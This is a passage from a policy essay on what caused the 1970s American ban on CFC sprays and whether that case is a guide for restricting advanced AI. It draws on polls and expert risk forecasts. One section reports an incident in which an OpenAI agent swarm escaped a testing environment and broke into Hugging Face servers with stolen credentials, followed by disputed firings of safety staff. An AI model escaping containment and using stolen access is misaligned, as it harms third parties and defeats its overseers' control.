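The public was receptive to the campaign. Friends of the Earth's British membership rose almost sevenfold between 1985 and 1990, to 200,000. The share of Britons who said they had chosen one product over another for environmental reasons grew from 19 percent in 1988 to 50 percent in 1990. At a conference in London in November 1988, a government minister said that the industry's progress justified leaving it to regulate itself. Porritt said that the industry had changed because of its customers. Both could be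 right, since a company that changes its product to avoid a boycott is still regulating itself.

Rowlands credits the boycott with helping to change the British government's position. The boycott cannot explain the government's change of position in 1987, which came before it and followed ICI's own change. It may help to explain why committees in both houses of Parliament criticised the government's record in the summer of 1988 and urged it to seek a cut of 85 percent, and why the Community's ministers agreed in March 1989 to end CFCs completely. But the new measurements of ozone loss and DuPont's withdrawal came in the same period, so the boycott was at most one cause among several.

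The order of events did differ in Britain. American shoppers had made their government's decision easier by turning against sprays before it acted. British shoppers bought more and more sprays in the late 1970s, and turned against them only after scientists had found the ozone hole, the largest British producer had given way and the government had signed a treaty. By then, campaigners could also point to cheap alternatives that Americans had been using for ten years.

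## Did an epistemic community bring about the restrictions?

In both the United States and Britain, scientists warned about CFCs before shoppers or officials acted, which is a reason to think that scientists did more than the public to bring about the restrictions. Peter Haas, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for this in 1992. He credited much of the regulation of CFCs to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who agree about a problem and what to do about it.

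Haas wrote mainly about the treaty negotiations of the 1980s, and his account fits that decade much better than it fits the spray ban. Between 1974 and 1978, the scientists whom officials trusted most advised waiting. Those who wanted a ban were a minority, and many colleagues disliked them for calling for one.

### What Haas meant

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

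- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, from which they can work out what a policy would achieve
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid
- a policy aim, which they pursue because they think it will make people better off.

Members of an epistemic community may come from several disciplines and need not hold formal meetings. They also need not be right, because Haas wanted to explain their influence. Forecasts of ozone loss had fallen by 1984, but this does not count against his theory.

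According to the theory, officials who face a problem such as an invisible change in the stratosphere may not know what their own interests are, let alone how to pursue them. They turn to specialists, who explain causes, rule out some options and suggest others. If specialists then take posts in national agencies and international bodies, their view becomes part of how those organisations routinely work, and one government can pass it on to others.

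Haas separated epistemic communities from other groups mainly by what their members have in common:

| Group | Shared beliefs about causes? | Shared values? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | No | Yes |
| Discipline or profession | Yes | No |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No |

Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, but Keynesian economists who push for a particular set of policies might be an epistemic community. Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by their behaviour. If new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. Even a very influential expert adviser does not qualify alone, because the theory depends on a network whose members check one another's claims and support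 one another when their views are unpopular.

### The community of the 1980s

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), an article in the same issue, applies the idea to ozone. Haas argued that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. They persuaded some people individually and "captured" some channels through which governments made decisions. Haas thought their most important influence was on the United States and DuPont, whose choices then changed the situation for everybody else.

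*The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a UCLouvain teaching chart of the community's members according to Haas, lists fourteen people. Nine were researchers, including Rowland, Molina, Cicerone, Stolarski, McElroy and Crutzen. The other five were officials: two from UNEP, the head of the EPA and two from the State Department.

Much of what these people did is easy to document. In the early 1980s, bodies including NASA, the Academy and the British government produced six separate reports on the state of ozone science. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist on the list, thought that industry was exploiting the differences between the reports, and organised researchers to write one international assessment, which appeared in 1986. Watson described this in an interview with the sociologist Grundmann, who reports it in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy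 Scientists* (2002). The American government also sent scientists abroad to argue for controls, and had its ambassadors make the same case.

The claim that members captured decision-making channels is harder to assess because it depends on who counts as a member. The list includes Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, but he was already a State Department official when the secretary of state gave him that job in 1985, as he told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005). He was a diplomat who came to agree with the scientists, so his role doesn't show that scientists gained decision-making power. And if the head of the EPA belonged to the community, the finding that the community influenced the EPA is partly true by definition. The theory would be easier to test if researchers counted only experts as members and then asked which officials those experts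 had persuaded, and when.

Most of the evidence also comes from the wrong decade to explain the spray ban. Haas did more than 35 interviews between 1988 and 1990, in the United States, Britain, France and at UNEP's headquarters in Nairobi, and used files from UNEP and the State Department. For the 1970s, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* relies on published histories, one of them co-written by the chemist Harold Schiff. The fourteen names include none of the officials who imposed the American ban.

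### Did the scientists of the 1970s qualify?

The scientists of 1974 to 1978 came closer to sharing beliefs about causes than to having any of the other three elements in Haas's definition. By 1976 most scientists working on the problem accepted the mechanism Molina and Rowland had proposed.

They also largely agreed that evidence meant laboratory reaction rates, balloon measurements and models that other groups could check. Rowland passed a mild version of Haas's test of behaviour in 1976, when he announced that chlorine nitrate chemistry meant his own estimates were too high. He did not withdraw from the debate, but the new chemistry had only reduced the predicted danger.

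Their values differed much more. When a congressional subcommittee asked Rowland to weigh the economy against the environment, he said that economic disruption should have "minimal weight" and possible environmental harm the maximum, according to Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes*. Lovelock thought governments had more urgent things to worry about. The Academy's committee took a position between the two.

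Many people besides the campaigners favoured some caution. Grundmann interviewed an American scientist who had for a time argued that humans had not caused the ozone hole, yet who compared acting under uncertainty to buying fire insurance. The interview took place in 1995, when the treaty was already a success, so it is weak evidence of what scientists thought twenty years earlier.

They disagreed on policy, since Rowland wanted a ban and neither Lovelock nor the Academy's committee did yet. Grundmann concludes that before the joint assessments of the 1980s there was "strictly speaking, no epistemic community", only a few scientists who dared to combine their findings with political demands.

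A small network fits Haas's idea of an epistemic community better than the scientific profession does. The IMOS task force, its sponsor Russell Peterson, the dissenting commissioner David Pittle, and Rowland and Molina all thought that the ozone-depletion theory was probably right, that officials should act before anyone observed damage, and that the country should start restricting CFCs. They had all four of Haas's elements, or nearly so, and two of them were trained scientists or engineers in public office, as his theory would predict. But the task force itself told the agencies to wait for the Academy's verdict, so the experts with the most authority were outside the network.

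### Three claims to test

To conclude that experts brought about the ban, one needs something like this argument:

1. The experts agreed.
2. Officials relied on them.
3. Without them, restrictions would have come later or been weaker.

Experts largely agreed on the mechanism of ozone depletion, but much less on the size of the danger, and they did not agree on the remedy. Christie (2009), in *The scientific consensus*, quotes a judgement that the only consensus in 1978 was about "a potentially serious, but as yet unconfirmed, danger". That limited consensus was enough for a ban on deodorant sprays. Grundmann, in *Ozone and climate*, concludes more generally that governments can adopt ambitious policies without a scientific consensus.

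Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, goes further and argues that governments acted while the science was becoming less certain and its forecasts were falling. The claim about forecasts does not fit the spray ban, because they fell only after the ban was in force. Pielke gives the Academy's 1976 estimate as 15 to 18 percent, which would make every later figure a reduction, but the best estimate that year was about 7 percent. Pielke is right, however, that officials did not wait for agreement about how much ozone the world would lose.

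Officials did rely on the scientists, but one effect was delay, because the FDA and the CPSC both put off a decision until the Academy had reported. Haas allowed for this, observing that decision makers may use expert information to justify a policy of "wait and watch". When the Academy did report, the agencies accepted its chemistry but didn't follow its advice on timing. Haas's theory can accommodate that too, since it leaves the final choice to officials. But if the theory covers officials who follow expert advice, use it to justify delay or ignore part of it, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

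**Restrictions would have come later or been weaker.** Without the discovery there would have been no ban, because nobody can see ozone or feel it thinning. If the discovery had been made but nobody had campaigned, restrictions would probably have come much later. Molina and Rowland's paper passed almost unnoticed until they went to the press three months later. Lovelock told Grundmann in 1995 that Rowland had "barnstormed" from town to town, and that without this the public and politicians would probably never have taken the issue seriously. Lovelock was an opponent with no reason to flatter Rowland, but he may still have exaggerated Rowland's role. He thought the alarm was overdone, and one man's campaigning was a convenient explanation for it. Other research groups were also publishing similar forecasts by the autumn of 1974.

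The Academy's endorsement was the agencies' best defence in court, but its policy advice may have slowed them slightly.

The third claim therefore holds for scientists as discoverers and probably for a few of them as campaigners. It is much weaker for a community that agreed on a policy, the kind of community Haas's theory requires.

### Who framed the uncertainty

Karen Litfin, another American political scientist, accepted that knowledge mattered but doubted that its meaning for policy was self-evident. In *Ozone discourses*, Litfin (1994) gave the central role to "knowledge brokers", intermediaries who present scientific findings in terms that suit a policy. As Hughes (2024) explains in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, this moves attention from the experts as a group to the language in which everybody argues. Scientists, officials, lawyers and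 companies can all be brokers. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), a review of Litfin's book, adds that for Litfin a broker's influence came from persuasion rather than from a particular office.

Brokers could honestly present a larger or smaller danger by choosing which growth rate for CFC emissions to use in the models. In one calculation that Haas cites, the projected harm to health was 90 percent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year than if they grew by 1.2 percent, with the same chemistry in both cases.

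Litfin wrote mostly about the Montreal negotiations, but her idea explains several things about the 1970s that Haas's does not. The NRDC built its petition on the Harvard group's forecast, which assumed rapid growth and gave dates within a reader's lifetime. DuPont pointed to the lack of observed damage. Cicerone told Congress that if the estimates were off by a factor of two, the problem could as easily be twice as bad as half as bad, which turned the industry's favourite argument, uncertainty, against it. The regulators' phrase "nonessential use" was probably the most effective framing. It changed the question from how much ozone the world would lose, which nobody could answer, to whether people needed CFCs in their hair spray.

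That framing won in Washington but not in London, where officials heard the same arguments and found them unconvincing at a time when Britain's chemical industry depended more on sprays. Litfin's approach is better at explaining how people argued than why some audiences were freer to be persuaded. The winning language is also easy to pick out afterwards. A fair test would be to identify which framing looked strongest in, say, the summer of 1976, before anyone knew what the agencies would do. Evidence also limited what the brokers could say, since the balloon flights had made it very hard to deny that CFCs reached the stratosphere.

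### Technology, business and the courts

Falkner gives companies the leading role because of what he calls technological power: governments can demand substitutes, but firms decide which ones to develop and how soon. He notes that aerosols were technically among the easiest uses of CFCs to convert, which explains well why the United States banned CFCs in sprays but not in refrigerators. Business interests also mattered to the treaty. As Grundmann (2018) notes in *Ozone and climate governance*, American makers that had already lost their spray business wanted their European competitors to face the same rules.

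Cheap hydrocarbons were available well before 1974, so although they made a ban less costly, they do not explain why anyone came to want one then. DuPont, the strongest company, opposed the ban and lost. Falkner deals mainly with 1988 to 1995, when governments had already decided to cut CFCs and the remaining questions were about technology. Pielke's emphasis on DuPont's HFC-134a does not help explain the restrictions on sprays either, because companies later promoted that gas mainly for refrigeration and air conditioning.

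Other accounts give ordinary people or their lawyers the leading role. In Grundmann's version of the spray ban, scientists called for it, the press spread the message, and consumers responded by choosing products without CFCs. (He mistakenly dates the ban to 1977 and attributes it to the Clean Air Act.) Unlike Haas's theory, his account explains why CFC use fell so far before the first deadline and why companies such as Johnson Wax broke with the rest of the industry. It doesn't explain why the agencies kept refusing to act through 1975, when sales were falling fastest, and then moved within a month of the Academy's report.

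Grundmann's larger claim, that public concern drove the treaty as well, rests partly on newspaper coverage. In the weeks before Montreal, the *New York Times* ran eight articles on the subject and the German press only two. Yet West Germany was among the European countries that most wanted strict rules, so the count is weak support for his claim. In April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain American environmentalists who were giving television interviews and prompting questions in Parliament. This is better evidence, because it suggests that their campaign was having an effect.

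The lawyers' part is easy to underrate because it was procedural. Unlike a newspaper story, a petition obliged an agency to reply and to give reasons for any refusal, which a dissenting commissioner could then attack. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits the attorney Alan Miller with a petition that compelled the EPA to draw up an action plan long before the science was certain. Miller advised on the paper, so this judgement is hardly neutral. The petition also probably dates from the 1980s, since the NRDC's petitions of 1974 and 1975 went to the CPSC and the FDA rather than the EPA. Both of those agencies turned the NRDC down at first, which shows that a petition could force an answer but could not supply the evidence needed for approval.

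### The same science without the petitions or the lost sales

Suppose Molina and Rowland had still published their paper and held their press conference, and the task force and the Academy had written the same reports on the same dates, but the NRDC had never petitioned anyone and Americans had kept buying as many CFC sprays as in 1973. Would there still have been a ban?

The early steps probably would not have changed much. Congress held its first hearing because of the scientists' warning, and the government already had researchers to ask. It would have made little difference if the CPSC had not refused twice, because the FDA regulated most CFC sprays.

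The FDA is the agency that would have been affected if the NRDC had not petitioned in July 1975. It might have started collecting information only after the Academy reported, more than a year later. Some of that work could have been done while the rule was being drafted, so a delay of up to a year seems a reasonable estimate. The final rule would then have come some time before the spring of 1979 instead of in March 1978.

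If sales had stayed at their 1973 level, the rule would have affected more cans and cost the industry more. The agencies expected it to affect 0.8 to 1.2 billion cans a year and cost the industry $169–267 million, or 21 to 22 cents a can if the two ranges correspond. At that rate, converting all of the roughly 1.6 billion CFC cans of 1973 would have cost about $350 million a year. Consumers' savings would have grown in proportion, and the ban would have removed up to 511 million pounds of CFCs instead of 300 million, so by these figures the case for it would have been at least as good.

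The politics would have been worse. Johnson Wax would have had less reason to break with DuPont, and without such defections the brands, fillers and can makers might have stayed on DuPont's side. They could have told a court that the Academy had recommended waiting, and no large manufacturer would have been advertising that sprays worked well without CFCs. The industry could also have gained from delay, because a rule that slipped beyond 1980 might have been abandoned under Reagan, as the EPA's proposal for other uses of CFCs was. But a year's delay would still have left time to spare.

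The petitions and the shoppers made the ban faster and more certain, but they may not have been necessary. Without them, a similar ban would most likely have come about a year later, with a smaller but real chance of no ban at all.

Even in this imagined version, scientists do not bring about the restrictions alone. The EPA and the FDA still have to reject the Academy's advice to wait, Congress still has to pass a law that covers household sprays, and the fillers still need a cheap gas to put in the can. British ministers had the same papers and the same gas available, but left CFC sprays on sale. Scientists started the process in both countries, since without them nobody would have known there was anything to regulate, but that did not determine the outcome.

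Haas wrote, fairly cautiously, that members of the community "contributed to the timing and stringency" of CFC regulation. That describes the 1980s reasonably well, but it fits the spray ban poorly, because the agencies decided sooner than the Academy had advised and restricted far fewer uses than the task force had thought the country would probably have to give up.

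## Do AI experts and the public stand where ozone scientists and consumers stood?

The expert-led account of the CFC ban is encouraging for people who hope governments will restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before it causes a catastrophe. Some researchers fear that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control or help someone kill huge numbers of people. Nobody has observed such a disaster, just as nobody had observed any ozone loss in 1974. If scientists secured the spray ban without mass public alarm, AI experts might be able to secure restrictions the same way.

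AI experts are less alarmed than the public on most questions that pollsters have put to both groups, while the comparison with the ozone case assumes they are more alarmed. Americans worry far more than AI experts do about jobs and about AI in daily life, and the two groups are about equally worried about false information. But when forecasters asked about the chance of a large disaster, experts gave the more alarming answer.

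### Daily life, jobs and misuse

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of public and expert views. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 adults it had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October it also surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States who had written or presented work for any of 21 AI conferences. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the adult population, but it could not weight the experts' answers because nobody has a definitive count of the profession. The expert results therefore represent only those who replied.

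| Share of each group | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

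The remaining 38 percent of each group were equally excited and concerned about AI in daily life. The share of the public who were more concerned than excited rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to about half in 2023 and has stayed there. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults the same question in June 2026 and found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

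Overall, 64 percent of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of the experts. But the experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, at 62 percent compared with 33 percent of the public. The two groups were closer on misuse. About two thirds of the experts were highly concerned that people would use AI to impersonate others, and the public was somewhat more worried.

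These experts work on AI, but perhaps few of them have studied its dangers. As with the Oregon psychologists' experts in 1976, we can infer little from their relative calm about the specialists who raised the alarm.

The experts' optimism also depends on who replied. Among the men, 63 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 36 percent of the women. Overall, 56 percent of the experts did, which implies that roughly three quarters of the respondents were men. Giving men and women equal weight would lower the overall figure to about 50 percent, still far above the public's 17 percent.

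A newer survey found a smaller gap between experts and the public on nearly the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel began with 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect, almost the same share as in Pew's survey, compared with 42 percent of the public.

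Most of the panel's members of the public took an active part in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the population, but weighting by age or education cannot correct for an unusual willingness to answer long questionnaires about AI. Pew's sample is a better guide to ordinary opinion, and its newer results are no more favorable to AI. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 16 percent of the 5,119 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) in February 2026 expected AI to be good for society, while 40 percent expected it to be bad.

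### The chance of a disaster

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

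Experts can expect such an event and still think AI will do more good than harm, just as people who think aviation is a great benefit still expect aeroplanes to crash. The threshold is also low for a period of almost 25 years. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

The public's lower estimate may follow from expecting less of AI. LEAP also asked when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. Both forecasts may have been too cautious, because in May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that one model could already reach that success rate on tasks of just over three hours, close to what experts had forecast for the end of the year. A person who thinks AI will improve slowly has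 less reason to expect it to black out a city. Many Americans therefore seem to dislike AI more than experts do while thinking it less powerful.

No comparison of similar quality exists for human extinction. LEAP asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it is rapid, but the institute published no estimate from the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that March, describes public understanding of the subject as an emerging area of study. People who attend a talk about extinction are also a poor sample of the public. So polls have not shown that experts fear extinction more than other people do.

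### How widely AI experts disagree

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers about extreme outcomes in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median estimate of about 5 percent for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

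Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objection that a preoccupation with speculative disasters distracts people from the discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to workers' rights that AI already causes. Lovelock made a similar argument about sprays and tropical forests. The critics' objection concerns priorities and does not show that the estimates are too high. A better reason to doubt the estimates is that people skilled at building AI systems may not be good at predicting how those systems will affect the world.

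Well-known individuals differ much more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several estimates of the chance of doom. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, has said 99.99 percent. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, has said 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

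These figures also measure different things, and another survey shows how much the definition matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts thought 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions.

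"Catastrophe" here included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, so that result is less alarming than it sounds beside a 5 percent chance of extinction. These criteria also differ widely in severity. If a life is valued at even $1 million, a million deaths are ten times as costly as $100 billion in losses.

| Source | Harm | Experts' estimate |
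|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of humanity killed within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| AI Impacts | Outcome as bad as extinction | About 5% (median) |

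Some of the disagreement remains when everybody answers the same question. Murphy and colleagues calculated that about half of the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an older study, compared two groups totalling 22 people. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12 percent. The ordinary spread of opinion is narrower, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed about AI.

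In 1976 the Academy's estimates of ozone loss ranged from 2 to 20 percent. Those are amounts, whereas the AI figures are probabilities. To compare them directly, we would need to know how likely the chemists of 1976 thought a loss of more than, say, 10 percent was.

The two groups of experts differ more clearly in how they disagree. Most of the atmospheric chemists accepted the same mechanism, put the same kinds of numbers into their models and could settle many disputes by measuring how fast a reaction ran in a laboratory. AI experts have no shared model for calculating the chance of a catastrophe, so when one estimate is 20 percent and another is 0.12 percent, they cannot trace the difference to one wrong number and measure it again.

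### Shared worries and separate remedies

Peter Haas defines an epistemic community as a group of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI from causing serious harm, probably share values, since that purpose draws many people to the field.

They agree less about causes. Some worry mainly about people who misuse AI, others about systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and others about a race in which companies release unsafe products. The Delphi experts, a broader group, rated dangerous capabilities and competition between developers as equally severe on average, at 3.49 out of 5. The causes can operate together, but they suggest different remedies. For example, better safeguards against misuse would do little about a system that escapes its developer's control.

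Researchers broadly accept that they can test what an AI model does today, but no accepted test shows whether a much more capable future system would remain under control. Atmospheric chemists couldn't test future ozone loss either, but they could test part of their theory with balloons.

A shared policy aim is even harder to find. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of the AI experts and about six in ten of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. People who share that worry can still disagree about what the government should require, of whom and when. Researchers who want companies to admit outside inspectors, for example, may oppose a halt to development. As in the 1970s, small networks with a common programme fit Haas's definition better than the field as a whole.

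International panels may bring researchers closer to agreement on the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, in which a large group of experts regularly reviews subjects ranging from biased algorithms to loss of control. In the 2026 edition, Axios notes, the experts judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The United Nations General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel in August 2025.

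The Bengio group does not recommend particular measures, and the UN asked its panel to inform policy without prescribing it. Both therefore avoid David Pittle's complaint about the Academy's advice on timing, but for the same reason they fail the last part of Haas's test, however influential they are.

### Experts who depend on the companies

Rowland and Molina did their research at a public university with government funding, and anyone with the right instruments could sample the air. By contrast, the companies that build the most advanced AI models employ many of the people who understand them best. These companies also decide how much of the models outsiders may see.

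Experts' opinions may also depend on where they work. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Company researchers may be reluctant to criticise their employers, or may know about precautions that academics cannot see. People who trust the companies may be more willing to work for them. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but a panel of mostly company researchers would probably trust the companies more than a panel of academics would.

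A dispute in October 2026 shows why access matters. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

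About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not disclose the specific violations.

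The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its technical staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

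In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied telling journalists about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest model. They feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify giving METR and other auditors less access, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against someone who causes it trouble. Whatever the reason, the three lost access to the models and records they had been worried about, whereas Rowland could still study the atmosphere even if chemistry departments stopped inviting him to speak.

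The case also shows why excluding company experts would be a mistake. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in from the inside only because OpenAI gave it access, and it needed employees such as Korbak to explain what had happened. DuPont and its rivals also paid for useful measurements while arguing against restrictions, but university chemists could check the results without DuPont's permission.

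### Worried people who use AI more

American production of spray cans fell by about a quarter between 1973 and 1977, whereas use of AI chatbots has risen. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49 percent of American adults had used one, up from 33 percent in 2024. Between the two surveys, Pew stopped limiting the question to people who had heard at least a little about chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). But someone who had never heard of chatbots was unlikely to have knowingly used one, so this change probably accounts for little of the rise.

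The figure would not reveal a boycott, because a person who tried a chatbot in 2024 and gave it up in disgust still counts in 2026 as having used one. Figures on cancelled subscriptions, regular use and people's reasons for stopping would be a better equivalent of the spray sales. Still, a large boycott would be surprising while so many people are trying chatbots for the first time.

Giving up AI may also be harder than giving up hair spray. A roll-on deodorant did much the same job as a spray, whereas a third of the adults who had used chatbots by 2024 found them extremely or very helpful. People also encounter AI in products they chose for other reasons. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 79 percent of the experts thought that Americans interacted with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27 percent of the public thought they did so that often. Of the public, 59 percent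 said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. Shoppers in 1975 who could not tell which spray cans contained CFCs were in a similar position, but they could avoid spray cans altogether.

Public pressure can also reach companies through politics. Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, according to Pew, and most worry that it will be regulated too little. These answers don't show how much people would do about it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters overestimated how prominent an issue AI would be for the public in 2025. Ozone ranked 14th among Americans' environmental worries when their government joined the Montreal Protocol, so an issue can be regulated without being prominent, but politicians then have less reason to hurry.

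Votes and local campaigns can put pressure on the AI industry for reasons unrelated to the safety researchers' warnings, so people's motives need checking before these actions are counted as support for the researchers. Somebody may vote for a candidate who promises to protect jobs from AI, or oppose a data centre (a large building full of computers that run AI) because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

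Giving up sprays had the same effect on the atmosphere whatever the shopper's reason, but people's reasons for campaigning about AI are likely to shape the remedy. A law that compensates displaced workers or makes data centres pay for their own power lines may be worth having, but it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A campaign that blocked enough data centres could still slow the development of such models, whatever its supporters' motives, unless the companies built elsewhere.

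## Which conditions behind the CFC ban hold for AI?

Most people who offer the ozone case as a model for AI mean the 1987 Montreal Protocol. But many of them want governments to act before a disaster, and the American spray ban is a closer example of that. Regulators banned the sprays before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, whereas the treaty's negotiators already knew about the hole over Antarctica.

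The spray ban depended on more than expert advice. Hair spray was a convenience, cheap gases could replace CFCs, and the FDA already had the power to regulate cosmetics. If similar conditions don't hold for AI, equally good scientific advice may achieve much less.

### Proposals and objections

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes bringing the most advanced AI research into one international body, with a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised models. It cites the CFC phaseout as a precedent. In its account, scientists discovered that the gases were making a hole in the ozone layer, and countries agreed to switch to safer ones. This leaves out the eleven years between scientists' warning about CFCs and the discovery of the hole, when many governments did little.

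*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) makes a more careful case. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a treaty to stop companies and governments from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper mentions CFCs alongside nuclear arms control to show that such a treaty is not unthinkable, then lists reasons why AI would be harder to restrict.

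*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope, and recommends that the core of future AI summits deal only with advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names three conditions that made the treaty work: scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial arrangements that countries thought fair. It warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of organisation and has more immediate effects on competition.

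In *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, host Tristan Harris presents the ozone treaty as a blueprint for AI. His guest Susan Solomon, who helped explain the ozone hole, thinks there may be "a big difference" between the two. She says that people in the 1970s were interested in the environment and demanded change, and that perhaps nothing would have happened if American spray sales had not fallen. So she does not credit experts alone for the outcome.

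Solomon attributes the success to the problem being personal, perceptible and practical to solve. This explanation fits the treaty better than the spray ban, because the damage was still imperceptible in 1978. The Center for Humane Technology (2025), which produces the podcast, says that 198 countries signed the treaty in Montreal, but Solomon says that only about 25 joined at first. The Center's figure makes the treaty look harder to imitate than it was.

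One commenter on Tom Dlal's 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post objects that ozone was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, few factories and easy substitutes. Another replies that a handful of companies also make the leading AI models.

Several other writers compare ozone with later problems other than AI. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* is about climate, and the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) is about cyber policy. *Lessons from Ozone* applies the case to climate and social media. It denies that consumers' choices explain the success on ozone, which is fair for the treaty but not for the American sprays.

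### Nonessential uses and substitutes

Sprays were a good place to start restricting CFCs because they were conveniences and produced most American CFC emissions. No use of AI is clearly both a convenience and the source of most of the risk.

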